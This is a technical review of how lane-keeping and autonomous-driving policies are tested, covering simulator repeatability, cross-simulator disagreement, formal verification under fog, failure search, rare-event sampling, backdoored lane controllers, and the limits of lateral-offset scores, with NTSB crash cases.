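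Before the main experiment in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping networks ten times on each of 16 roads in three simulators. No run failed, but the paper reports only that the variation in maximum offset stayed below 0.7 metres. Variation close to that limit would be most of a 0.85-metre margin, so passing every run doesn't guarantee that a policy's maximum offset is consistent between runs.

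### Lane departures vary less than collisions

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a later model related to Transfuser. Each scenario covers about 150 metres and contains one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They called a scenario flaky if the count of any type of infraction changed between runs, even if the car failed every time. By this broad definition, 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky.

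In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. It's unclear how much of the difference is due to the simulators, because the driving programs, scenarios and types of infraction also differed.

In all 220 CARLA scenarios, sensor readings or driving commands differed between runs. In 217 scenarios, the differences appeared within the first three observations, so the team suspects that they come from how CARLA sets up a scene. To track how the differences grew, the team multiplied together the similarity scores of every observation and command so far. The product fell below 10% within 12 seconds, but those 12 seconds contain 480 scores, so a product of 10% corresponds to an average similarity of about 99.5%.

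Very little of the flakiness involved lane position. Across the 96 flaky scenarios, the standard deviation between repetitions averaged 0.32 for the number of collisions with vehicles and 0.02 for the number of lane departures. One extra departure in one of ten repetitions gives a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the departure count could have varied in at most seven of the 220 scenarios, or about 3%.

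This supports the finding from the empty road, but a count can also be stable because the event is rare. If the car stays in its lane in all ten repetitions, the count is zero each time, no matter how much the offset varies. A known fault in this version of CARLA's collision detection may also have increased the variation in collisions.

### The same road in another simulator

Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can give a different result from another simulator. Sorokin and colleagues tested the same network on a 70-metre road with three bends in Udacity, BeamNG and Donkey, a simulator for small self-driving cars. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two. Unfamiliar graphics probably don't fully explain such differences, because the team had trained its networks on images from all three simulators.

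In the main experiment, a search program repeatedly altered roads to make the car fail, defined as a maximum offset above 2.2 metres. The team then repeated a sample of the failures five times in each simulator the search had not used, and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed every time. On average, they confirmed 47% of the failures found with one simulator. Simulators probably disagree less often on ordinary roads, because the search favours roads that trigger one simulator's peculiarities.

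*Two is Better Than One* presents an earlier method, digital siblings, which runs separate searches in two simulators, repeats each simulator's tests in the other, and merges the results into a map. The map groups roads by their number of turns and sharpest curve, and scores them by maximum lateral position. The merged map predicted failures better than either simulator did alone, but these were failures of a digital twin, a simulated copy of a small physical car.

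Sorokin and colleagues instead ran every candidate road in two simulators during the search and favoured roads on which both gave similar results. They confirmed 70% of the failures found this way in the third simulator, compared with 65% for digital siblings. Comparing these figures with the 47% for single simulators favours the two-simulator methods, because their failures had already occurred in two simulators and needed confirmation in only one more.

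The best pair of simulators depended on the network. For DAVE-2, the team confirmed 99% of the failures that occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey. For TCP, a network that also receives the planned path, they confirmed only 25% of the failures that occurred in both. Agreement between two simulators therefore does not reliably predict even the result in a third.

### From the simulator to the road

A policy can pass its tests in a simulator that is easier than real driving and then fail on the road, while a simulator that is too hard may lead engineers to spend time on failures that would never happen. For lateral position, the simulator's model of the vehicle matters as much as its images. If the simulator leaves out a 0.2-second steering delay, for example, a real car travelling at 30 metres a second will respond to every correction 6 metres later than the simulated one.

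Research on this gap has concentrated on images and other sensor data. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Perception was a focus of 105 studies, and actuation (steering, braking and the vehicle's motion) was a focus of 40. Thirty-seven studies measured vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering, and nine measured lane keeping or car following.

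At least 48 of the 136 studies whose set-up included actuation had no reference, real or simulated, to check the simulated motion against. Lambertenghi and colleagues also couldn't determine how many studies had traced a difference in sensor data through to the car's behaviour and then to a changed verdict. So there is little published evidence on how closely lateral position error in a simulator matches the error on a real road.

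### Remedies and their limits

Chance and colleagues recommend fixing the time step, keeping the processor load at or below 75%, and ending a run at the first collision. These measures kept the variation below 1 centimetre in their scenes, though the load limit may differ on another computer. The measures don't guarantee the same verdict on every run. Amini and colleagues fixed the random seeds they could control and made the simulator wait for the driving program at each step, yet verdicts still changed in up to 74% of tests.

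Repeating each run shows how much variation remains. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, 30 scenarios take about 25 hours. Ten repetitions can still miss a rare failure.

The tester also has to decide how to combine the repetitions. In BeamNG's town, Amini and colleagues found that 240 of 1,000 tests broke the lane requirement when they counted one run of each, and 669 did when they counted the worst of ten. Each of those 669 tests also passed at least once, so no test would have failed under a rule that required ten failures out of ten. Reporting the share of repetitions that fail, with a confidence interval, preserves the difference between a test that fails once in ten runs and one that fails nine times.

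Some researchers discard flaky tests instead. This can remove the most informative roads, because a verdict is most likely to change when the car comes close to the limit. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one in which the simulation broke the laws of physics. In 28 of the tests, the repetitions differed, but they all looked like normal driving.

Repeating a test can't correct a faulty model. If the simulated tyres grip too well, 1,000 runs will give a precise estimate of the wrong offset. A second simulator may reveal the error if its developers modelled the tyres differently, but simulators often share assumptions. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the reported benefits of combining simulators don't show that results on which simulators agree will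 also hold on the road. A failure that appears in only one simulator still deserves investigation, since that simulator may be the one modelling the relevant behaviour correctly.

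## Failures in conditions the runs did not include

Repeating a drive or moving it to another simulator still tests only the conditions the tester chose. A policy may stay in its lane on every clear day but leave it in fog, and its lateral error in clear weather may not predict the failure.

Ghalan and colleagues tested two networks on the same simulated arterial road in CARLA. In clear weather, their largest offsets over three laps were 1.37 and 1.30 feet (42 and 40 centimetres), both within the lane margin of 67 centimetres. In fog, at night and in low sun, the network with the 42-centimetre offset left its lane on every lap, while the other stayed inside it.

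The team trained one network in clear conditions only (clear-trained) and another in all four conditions (mixed-trained). They also trained a pair for a highway. The table gives each network's largest offset in metres.

| Condition | Highway, clear-trained | Highway, mixed-trained | Arterial, clear-trained | Arterial, mixed-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Fog | 0.40 | 0.11 | left lane | 0.59 |
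| Night | left lane | 0.26 | left lane | 0.30 |
| Low sun | left lane | 0.16 | left lane | 0.67 |

On the highway, the better network at least had the smaller offset in clear weather. But no one could tell from an offset of 28 centimetres that the network would manage fog and fail at night. On the arterial road, the clear-weather offsets differed by 2 centimetres, and more laps in clear weather would only have made the estimate of that difference more precise.

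### Checking every strength of fog at once

A drive in fog tests the policy at one density of fog. Ghalan and colleagues used formal verification to cover the densities between those tested. This method calculates a guarantee for every input in a defined set without running the policy on each one.

They began by using a simulator to render each view of the road twice from exactly the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They used 133 camera positions on the arterial road. They had first tried a real-world dataset, but it pairs images from separate drives, so the paired images also differ in viewpoint.

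They then blended the two images pixel by pixel:

$$x_p(s)=x_p^{\text{clear}}+s\,\big(x_p^{\text{cond}}-x_p^{\text{clear}}\big),\qquad 0\le s\le 1 .$$

Here p is the position and s is the strength of the condition. The image is clear at s = 0 and is the full fog image at s = 1. At s = 0.5, every pixel is halfway between its clear and full-fog values. This reduces thousands of pixel values to one unknown number, s.

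The next step, bound propagation, follows the whole range of s through the network. These networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a toy network with two such units changes its steering, in degrees, by

$$2\max(0,s)-4\max(0,\,s-0.5).$$

The change is zero at s = 0 and s = 1, so tests in clear weather and in full fog would show no effect. At s = 0.5 it is one degree. The change is the difference between two terms that each range from 0 to 2 as s goes from 0 to 1, so it must lie between −2 and 2. This range is wider than the true one, 0 to 1, but it contains every possible value of the change. Dividing the range of s into 16 pieces and bounding the change on each piece separately narrows the result to between −0.125 and 1.125.

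Ghalan and colleagues also used 16 pieces, with an algorithm called CROWN that calculates tighter ranges by enclosing each unit's output between two straight lines. The calculated range can be too wide but never too narrow, so a policy whose range is within the limit stays within it for every image in the set, though a policy whose range exceeds the limit might also stay within it.

Finally, the team took the difference between the steering on the blended image and on the clear one at each position, averaged the differences along the lap, and compared the average with a limit of 0.84 degrees. A constant error of that size would use up the lane margin in 1.85 seconds. Averaging cancels brief errors that soon reverse. When the team used the single worst image instead, the calculation rejected policies that drove cleanly.

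A policy is certified for a condition if the average stays within the limit however the condition's strength varies along the road. With ten possible strengths at each of 133 positions, there are 10¹³³ combinations, too many to test by driving. The calculation covers them all in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### Where the calculation and the drives agreed

The clear condition passes automatically because the method measures every change from the clear image. The calculation agreed with the drives in ten of the remaining 12 combinations of network, road and condition.

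All six highway results agreed, but they are weaker evidence because the team had fitted the 1.85 seconds to drives on that same highway. Still, the highway verdicts would hold for a fairly wide range of durations. The arterial road is the better test because the team kept the 1.85 seconds unchanged there, and four of its six results agreed. In the other two, the mixed-trained network drove cleanly in fog and at night but was not certified.

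A certificate limits how much a condition changes a policy's average steering. It does not limit the offset or account for how well the policy steers in clear weather, so certificates can't be used to rank policies by how well they drive. On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network stayed closest to the centre at night, where the team couldn't certify it. The team did certify it for low sun, where its largest offset equalled the lane margin to the nearest centimetre.

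### Worse in half the fog

On the arterial road, fog shifted the clear-trained network's average steering most at a strength of 0.41, where the shift was 1.01 times the limit, compared with 0.69 times at full strength. In low sun, the shift was 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60 and 0.37 times at full strength. A calculation using only the full-strength images would have passed this network in both conditions.

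The car left its lane in full-strength fog and in full-strength low sun, but the calculated shift was inside the limit in both conditions. The team attributes these departures to a shift that exceeded the limit at some other strength, which can't have caused them. The method correctly refused the certificates, but its calculation missed both failures at the strength the car drove in.

Averaging over the whole lap is a likely reason. The limit applies to an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, or about 17 metres of road, but the lap is 2.3 kilometres long. If fog makes the network steer too far left in one bend and too far right in another, the two errors cancel in the average even if the car leaves its lane in both bends. A certificate based on that average therefore doesn't rule out a lane departure on a short stretch.

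The fog result is also very close to the limit. If the assumed duration were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the shift at a strength of 0.41 would be within the limit. The low-sun result is less sensitive to the assumed duration. At 1.5 seconds, its shift would still be 1.23 times the limit.

### Why two clean drivers got no certificate

In the drives, each condition had the same strength along the whole road. No single strength of fog or night pushed the mixed-trained network's average steering past the limit, which is consistent with its clean laps. The certificate is stricter because it must also hold when the strength changes from one position to the next. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of changing strength that shifted the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. They checked these patterns on the network itself, so the refusals to certify it were not false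 alarms caused by a loose calculation.

How much this matters depends on how likely such patterns are. Real fog is patchy, and there are dark gaps between street lights. But the worst pattern has to push the steering the same way at nearly every position, which would be an unusual coincidence. The refusals also depend on the assumed duration, since both patterns would be within the limit at 1.5 seconds.

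Other evidence suggests that fog on this road was hard. The team trained 16 more mixed-trained networks, in two sizes with eight random seeds each, and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that reached the fog part failed it.

The experiment covers two roads in one simulator, with a car driving at a constant 20 mph. The networks are small because the calculation takes more computation as they grow. The largest has about 102,000 units. The method also needs the network's weights, which an outside tester may not have.

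The blended images are a bigger concern, because the network could react to them differently than to the conditions they imitate. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, whereas a blend fades everything by the same proportion. A blend of day and night contains daylight and headlight beams at once. The team first tried to generate fog with a standard formula, and the images matched CARLA's fog fairly well, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to CARLA's. They also had to leave out rain, because CARLA draws it with random variation that a blend of two images can't represent.

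Nobody has yet driven the networks at the intermediate strengths, so the failures there are still predictions. They would be simple to check with a closed-loop test in thinner fog, because CARLA's fog density is adjustable.

### Searching for failures

Directed search only requires the ability to run the policy, not access to the network's weights. A program uses the results of earlier runs to choose more dangerous ones. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search, a common form of directed search. The program runs a varied set of scenarios and scores how close each came to failure. It then creates new scenarios by mixing the settings of two earlier ones, favouring the most dangerous, and changing the result slightly. It runs and scores these in turn, repeating the cycle until the time runs out.

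The tester has to supply the range of each setting, a score and a rule for what counts as failure. For lane keeping, the largest offset in a run is a natural score, and Sorokin and colleagues used it in their study of simulator ensembles. Unlike a count of lane departures, it shows that a road with a largest offset of 0.6 metres is closer to causing a failure than one with 0.3, so the program can start from the first road.

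The search works only if danger builds up gradually. If a policy drives perfectly until a particular shadow falls across the lane, runs without the shadow show no sign of the failure, and the search does little better than chance. The search is also limited to the ranges it was given, so a program that varies only the shape of the road will never find a failure in fog.

Within those limits, search can find many more failures than random testing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a method that ranks risky points in simulated drives and concentrates its tests there. Across two learned driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, its failure rate was 129% higher than that of random testing. Most of the improvement came from InterFuser, as the gain for Transfuser was only 37%. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in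 Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where random simulation had found none.

A search for failures may need thousands of runs, so simulator speed also matters. *SimFusion* trains a classifier to predict when a fast, simple simulator will give the same result as a slow, detailed one, and uses the slow one only when the results might differ. In scenarios with pedestrians or other cars, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator.

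Search can also find failures inside a drive the policy has already passed. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) kept the track and weather fixed and changed the car's starting position, direction and speed. Their program, GenBo, looks for two nearly identical starting states, one from which the policy keeps the car in its lane and one from which it does not. It makes a series of small changes to a safe state, then locates the point of failure by binary search, which takes few simulations.

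Starting states on the edge of failure show how far the car can be from its usual path before the network can no longer recover, which the offset in an ordinary run does not measure. Two policies that both stay within 10 centimetres of the centre may differ greatly in how far out they can recover. Well-trained versions of DAVE-2 reached the edge of failure at much more difficult starting states than poorly trained ones did. Biagiola and Tonella then had an automatic expert driver demonstrate recoveries from such states and retrained two good networks on the recordings. On separate tracks, the retrained networks succeeded up to three times as often on average.

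However, a directed search does not measure the risk of failure in ordinary driving, because the program chooses runs that are likely to be dangerous. If a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 such runs, its failure rate in ordinary driving could be 5% or one in a million.

### Estimating the risk of rare failures

Rare-event simulation also concentrates on dangerous runs, but it keeps track of how unlikely they are. In importance sampling, the simplest version, the tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weights each run by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it in the test.

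Suppose fog occurs in 1% of drives, and a tester runs 100 drives in fog and 100 in clear weather. Each foggy run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each clear one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 20 foggy runs and no clear ones fail, the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{20\times 0.02+0\times 1.98}{200}=0.002,$$

or one drive in 500. A random sample of 200 drives would contain about two in fog and would probably include no failures at all.

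The estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repeated tests, but a single test can be far off. One failure in clear weather would raise the estimate from 0.2% to about 1.2%, because each clear run represents so much ordinary driving. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the general point that confidence in such an estimate is hard to state when there are few simulations, and proposes a version with guarantees for finite samples.

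Importance sampling needs a good guess about where the failures are. Multilevel splitting can find them along the way by breaking one rare event into several common ones. Let Y be the largest offset in a run, and suppose that a lane departure means an offset above 0.85 metres. Then

$$P(Y>0.85)=P(Y>0.40)\times P(Y>0.60\mid Y>0.40)\times P(Y>0.75\mid Y>0.60)\times P(Y>0.85\mid Y>0.75).$$

If each of these four probabilities is one in ten, the chance of a departure is one in 10,000, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten, each of which takes a few hundred runs. To get more runs that pass 0.40 metres, the program copies the conditions of runs that already did so and changes them slightly at random. It keeps a change only if the offset still passes 0.40 metres, and an acceptance rule keeps common conditions more frequent than rare ones. The program then repeats this at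 0.60 metres and so on.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used this method on an early version of OpenPilot. They simulated a stretch of highway in CARLA with five other vehicles and varying weather, in runs of at most ten seconds. They scored runs by time to collision rather than lateral offset and counted anything under 0.1 seconds as a failure. The failure rate was about one in 10,000 runs, or about one per 1,250 miles at the speeds in the test.

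Random sampling would need about a million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 10%. Norden and colleagues ran about 160,000 random simulations as a reference, which would contain only about 16 failures at that rate. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten for the same number of runs. The team then trained a generator on the failures and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance by a factor of about 100. Random sampling was more efficient than splitting for events more common than one in 1,000, so a tester who suspects a policy leaves its lane once in 50 runs doesn't need these methods.

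Most failures in the runs occurred in direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash in the rain, OpenPilot estimated the lane boundaries incorrectly.

As with random runs, the estimate holds only for the assumed distribution of traffic and weather. Norden and colleagues also acknowledge that no search method can correct for a simulator with unrealistic images or traffic. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods with input from industry, practitioners reported that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables are a key limitation.

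### Rare visual cues

Some failures depend on visual cues that few test runs contain, though many of these cues are ordinary. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that, on real roads, faded or low-contrast lane markings frequently caused cars to deviate from their lane or the system to switch off.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied natural patterns, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks, that resemble or hide lane markings. They tested LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model, in eight CARLA scenes with and without these patterns. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. The failure rate was 77.5% with the patterns and 11.25% without.

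That threshold is strict. A car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane would still be well inside the lane when it reached the threshold. The team repeated each scene five times, and 11.25% of 40 drives is not a whole number, so the rates may be percentages of frames instead of drives. The team's tests with small robot vehicles on a model road are easier to interpret. A robot that steered by a lane-detection network completed 32 of 40 runs without a collision in normal conditions and nine of 40 with shadows or road damage. A second robot, which used vision-language models, completed 23 of 40 and four of 40 in the same conditions.

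An attacker can also plant a cue. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a system works normally until a particular trigger appears. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), the goal is a lane detector that outputs correct lane lines on ordinary images and wrong ones on images that contain the trigger. A low lateral error in ordinary runs is no evidence against such an attack, because the attacker wants ordinary runs to go well.

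In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues measured how a trigger can affect a car's position in its lane. They compared clean and tampered lane-keeping controllers in CARLA on the same altered road surface. The lane margin was 0.755 metres.

| Controller type | Clean, largest offset | Tampered, largest offset |
|---|---|---|
| PID | about 0.76 m | about 2.05 m |
| LQR | about 0.76 m | about 1.65 m |

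The clean controllers brought the car just to the line, while the tampered ones put 62% and 43% of the car's width over the line. This difference is partly by design, because the team chose a cue just strong enough to bring a clean controller to the line. The comparison also doesn't show how closely the two kinds of controller match in ordinary driving, although the attack's design requires the tampered ones to behave normally there. The controllers are conventional ones with a few parameters tuned from data, so the result applies only indirectly to neural networks.

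Directed search did little to expose the tampering. In a related test, with controllers meant to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, Burbano and colleagues ran a search tool called Acero for more than 15 hours on each of two tampered controllers. It found one crash for one controller and none for the other. Acero always chooses the action that looks most dangerous at the next moment, but before this failure occurs, the cars go through a phase in which they seem to be getting safer.

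Random runs are even less likely to reveal the failure. If a trigger appears in one run in 1,000, a test of 100 random runs has a 90% chance of missing it. If the trigger never occurs by accident, no number of random runs will reveal it. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a coordinated movement by nearby cars rather than an object on the road, so it can't occur in a lane-keeping test on an empty road.

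Burbano and colleagues therefore built their defences into the controller's tuning. The simpler defence penalises large parameter values. It reduced the maximum amount by which tampering could amplify a disturbance. This held for both lane-keeping controllers, but for only one of the two controllers that kept a distance from the car ahead.

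## Dangerous driving that leaves the offset small

Fog, shadows and planted cues can make a car leave its lane, so a test that includes them will show a larger offset. Other dangerous driving hardly changes the offset, even if it happens in every run. A car can hit a stopped vehicle without moving sideways, or drive into the wrong place and still show a small offset because the tester measures from the wrong line.

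### A perfect score that ends in a crash

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) in the exact centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, on a straight road 1.2 kilometres long. One kilometre along, another car of the same width is stopped in the middle of the lane. One hypothetical policy drives on, a second brakes, and a third moves 2.3 metres sideways into the empty lane alongside, leaving half a metre between the cars. The third policy takes two seconds to move out, four to pass and two to move back.

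| Policy | Outcome | Mean absolute offset | Maximum | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Hits the car at 72 km/h | 0 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Brakes | Stops behind the car | 0 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Goes around | Passes safely | 0.23 m | 2.30 m | 6.5 s |

The policy that crashes and the one that stops both get a perfect score, and the only policy that scores worse avoided the crash. Repeating the test a thousand times would give the same result.

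In many tests, including the 2022 CARLA study, the policy doesn't control braking. Grading only its steering is reasonable in those tests, but the grade doesn't cover the whole car. Someone still has to test whether the car stops for obstacles.

### Headway, speed and signals

Headway is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed. A car that follows 15 metres behind another at 30 metres a second has a headway of half a second. If both cars are travelling at that speed and the leading car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a following car that brakes equally hard but starts one second later will hit it. The collision happens three seconds after the leading car begins to brake, with the following car going 6 metres a second faster. If the leading car never brakes, the run ends without any sign of the danger. The wet-night failures in Yang and colleagues' study also came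 from the gap in front, not from the steering.

Speed affects the offset only where it makes steering harder, mainly in bends. On a straight road, a car can travel far above the speed limit and stay centred. Its braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so it is about 2.6 times as long at 72 mph as at 45 mph.

The offset doesn't depend on traffic signals, so a car that runs a red light can follow the same line as one that crosses on green.

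### What other checks add

In *SCENORITA*, Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021) built a program that searches for dangerous scenarios using five checks based on grading rules from the developers of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They ran 31,413 simulated tests of Apollo on maps of three places in California. According to the paper, leading earlier tools checked only whether the car reached its destination without a collision and whether it left the road.

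| Check | What it adds to a lateral position error | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, even from the lane centre | Near misses |
| Speeding | Exceeding the limit for the lane | A legal speed that is too high for fog or a short gap |
| Unsafe lane change | Driving on the line between two lanes for too long | Poor steering inside the lane |
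| Fast acceleration | Discomfort and motion sickness | Danger at a steady speed |
| Hard braking | Discomfort, and sometimes a late reaction | A failure to brake at all |

The collision check adds the most for safety because it distinguishes the first two policies in the example. The hard-braking check can penalize a policy for a necessary emergency stop, so a tester has to read it together with the collision check.

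The search found 1,026 distinct violations, compared with 826 for random testing. Those totals include uncomfortable braking as well as crashes, so they don't show how much dangerous driving each method found. The search also uses the distance to other road users to steer tests towards collisions, and that distance gives the tester some information about near misses.

None of these five checks directly tests headway or obedience to traffic lights, and a car that drifts onto an empty verge could pass all five. Lateral position error would detect the drift, so the checks are better used alongside it than in place of it.

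### When avoiding an obstacle raises the error

A policy that steers around obstacles will have a higher lateral position error on a road with obstacles than on an empty one. In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real two-ton off-road vehicle. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning in the BeamNG simulator, then used it to drive the vehicle on a track near Pittsburgh without further training. The track had no lane, so they measured cross-track error from a planned path.

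| | Open track | Track with barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-track error | 0.45 m | 1.50 m |
| Average share of the route completed | 100% | 71% |
| Mean speed | 3.41 m/s | 2.29 m/s |
| Length | 800 m | 120 m |

Wu and colleagues attribute the higher error to the vehicle leaving the path to avoid barrels and then returning. That probably explains much of the difference, but the two tests also differ in length, speed and terrain. On average, the vehicle covered only 71% of the route with barrels, so the mean error of 1.50 metres may include failed attempts as well as successful detours, and the mean alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

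A simulated experiment shows the conflict more clearly. Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, rank the safety rules so that avoiding a collision takes priority over staying in the lane. Their network first proposes a command u, such as a steering angle. Each rule j translates into a condition $A_ju\ge c_j$, and the program makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies it:

$$\Pi_j(u)=u+\frac{\max(0,\;c_j-A_ju)}{\lVert A_j\rVert^2}\,A_j^{\top}.$$

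The program applies the rules in order, with the most important last. Suppose the network's steering command is zero (straight ahead), the lane rule allows at most 2 degrees to the left, and avoiding a parked car requires at least 5. The lane rule leaves the command at zero, and the collision rule then raises it to 5 degrees. In the opposite order, the collision rule would raise it to 5, the lane rule would cut it back to 2, and the car would hit the parked car.

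Wong and colleagues compared two versions of PoSafeNet with a plain network and three earlier methods, which don't rank their rules. One version of PoSafeNet selects a single order for the rules, and the other blends the commands from several permitted orders. They tested each earlier method with and without a lane-keeping rule. They trained all of them by imitation and ran each 100 times in the VISTA simulator. The table is sorted by mean deviation from the lane centre, probably in metres, with the lowest first.

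| Method | Mean deviation | Runs with a crash | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.396 | 85% | 1.9% |
| BarrierNet, with lane rule | 0.939 | 100% | 0% |
| PoSafeNet, blended | 1.028 | 0% | 19.9% |
| ABNet, with lane rule | 1.174 | 75% | 6.6% |
| ABNet, no lane rule | 1.232 | 0% | 31.4% |
| BarrierNet, no lane rule | 1.364 | 0% | 28.9% |
| PoSafeNet, single order | 1.404 | 0% | 36.7% |
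| DFBNet, with lane rule | 1.509 | 0% | 37.7% |
| DFBNet, no lane rule | 1.514 | 0% | 37.9% |

The policy with the lowest deviation crashed in 85% of its runs, and the only policy that never left its lane crashed in every run. If a crash ended the run, cutting runs short may have lowered the deviations of the policies that crashed, but it can't explain the crashes themselves. When the lane rule was added, BarrierNet's crash rate rose from 0% to 100% and ABNet's rose from 0% to 75%.

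PoSafeNet's results are encouraging but limited. Even with no crashes in 100 independent runs, its crash rate could be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper bound). The paper includes a proof that PoSafeNet respects the ranking under certain conditions, but those conditions may not hold in the driving task, so the evidence there is only experimental.

The deviation is still useful once a tester has excluded the policies that crash. Among the rest, blended PoSafeNet spent about 20% of the time outside the lane and DFBNet about 38%, so DFBNet probably left the lane for longer than it needed to. That difference could matter a great deal on a road with oncoming traffic.

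Another remedy is to measure the offset from a path that goes around the obstacle. A good detour then scores well, but the score depends on who or what drew the path.

### Which line is the centre?

A lane can have three different centre lines. The true centre is midway between the lane's actual edges. The map's waypoints mark where the map-maker put the centre, and the car's software may estimate a third line from the markings it detects.

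Suppose the reference line lies e metres to the left of the true centre. With offsets to the left counted as positive,

$$y_{\text{true}}=y_{\text{measured}}+e .$$

If the measurement error e is 0.5 metres, a car with a measured offset of zero is actually half a metre left of centre. With a lane margin of 0.85 metres, it is only 35 centimetres from crossing the left line. At a measured offset of 0.4 metres to the left, it would be 5 centimetres over the line.

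Simulators usually draw the road and place the waypoints from the same map, so the reference line tends to match the road closely. Real roads can change after they are mapped. Before a Ford crashed in a Philadelphia work zone in 2024, the highway department had shifted the lanes sideways and cut the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. The car's map still had the old limit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). If a map's lane positions are out of date in the same way, a car can follow its reference line accurately and still be in the wrong place.

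Offsets can be misleading even with a correct map if the program measures them from the nearest waypoint in any lane. Suppose a car drifts steadily from the centre of one 3.5-metre lane to the centre of the next in four seconds. Its measured offset rises to 1.75 metres and then falls back to zero. Over a minute of otherwise perfect driving, the drift adds only 6 centimetres to the mean offset, and the score would be no worse if the second lane carried oncoming traffic. The tester can avoid this by fixing the intended lane before the run.

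If the offset comes from the car's own lane detector, a detection error can affect both the steering and the score. If the detector misidentifies a tar seam as a lane line, the car will steer by the seam and record almost no error. Sato and Chen avoided this problem in their attacks on lane detectors because their simulator supplied the true lane centre. A tester on a real road needs an independent measurement, such as accurate satellite positioning and a recent survey of the lane.

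### Good driving away from the centre

Drivers often move away from the lane centre on purpose. Suppose a truck 2.55 metres wide is in the next lane, and both lanes are 3.5 metres wide. If both vehicles are centred, a car 1.8 metres wide passes with a gap of about 1.3 metres. Moving 30 centimetres away from the truck widens the gap to about 1.6 metres and still leaves 55 centimetres to the line on the other side. That may well be safer, but it adds 30 centimetres to the offset while it lasts. Drivers make similar adjustments for cyclists, parked cars and potholes.

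A policy trained on human driving may copy this behaviour. Chen and colleagues measured their networks' lateral error from the human driver's path. This avoids penalising a good adjustment, but it also treats the driver's bad habits as correct.

Junctions often have no lane lines. A map can still supply a path through the junction, but several paths may be equally reasonable. On a right-angle turn between two lanes, one car might follow an arc with a 10-metre radius, while another drives further straight ahead and then turns on an arc with a 6-metre radius. Both start and finish at the lane centre, but halfway round the turn their paths are 1.66 metres apart. If the tester uses one path as the reference line, the car on the other path gets a large error for a normal turn.

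Excluding junctions from the score is therefore reasonable, much as Bojarski and colleagues excluded turns from their road results. But junctions are also where cars meet crossing traffic and pedestrians. Twenty junctions of 25 metres each make up only 5% of a 10-kilometre route, so a reader might not notice that the score excludes them.

### The Tesla that followed the wrong lines

Road splits can also be confusing, because the lines on either side of a lane begin to separate. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X approached a split on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Its driver was using Autopilot, which combined lane keeping with automatic speed control. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how the car moved left into the gore, the paved area between the main lanes and the exit ramp, and hit a crash barrier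 at about 71 mph. The driver died.

CollisionWeek's *NTSB says Tesla crash investigation demonstrates limitations todays ADAS systems* (2020) describes the start of the crash sequence using the car's data. Between ten and six seconds before the crash, the Tesla was travelling at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet (25 metres) behind another vehicle, a headway of about 0.9 seconds. At 5.9 seconds before the crash, about 560 feet from the point of impact, the lane-keeping system began steering left towards the gore.

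According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the car was nearly centred in the gore about 3.5 seconds before impact and was tracking the painted lines on both sides of it. The system was following the wrong lines, so the car's offset measured from them would have been close to zero. An offset measured from the centre of the lane the car had left would have been large and would have shown the failure seconds before the crash.

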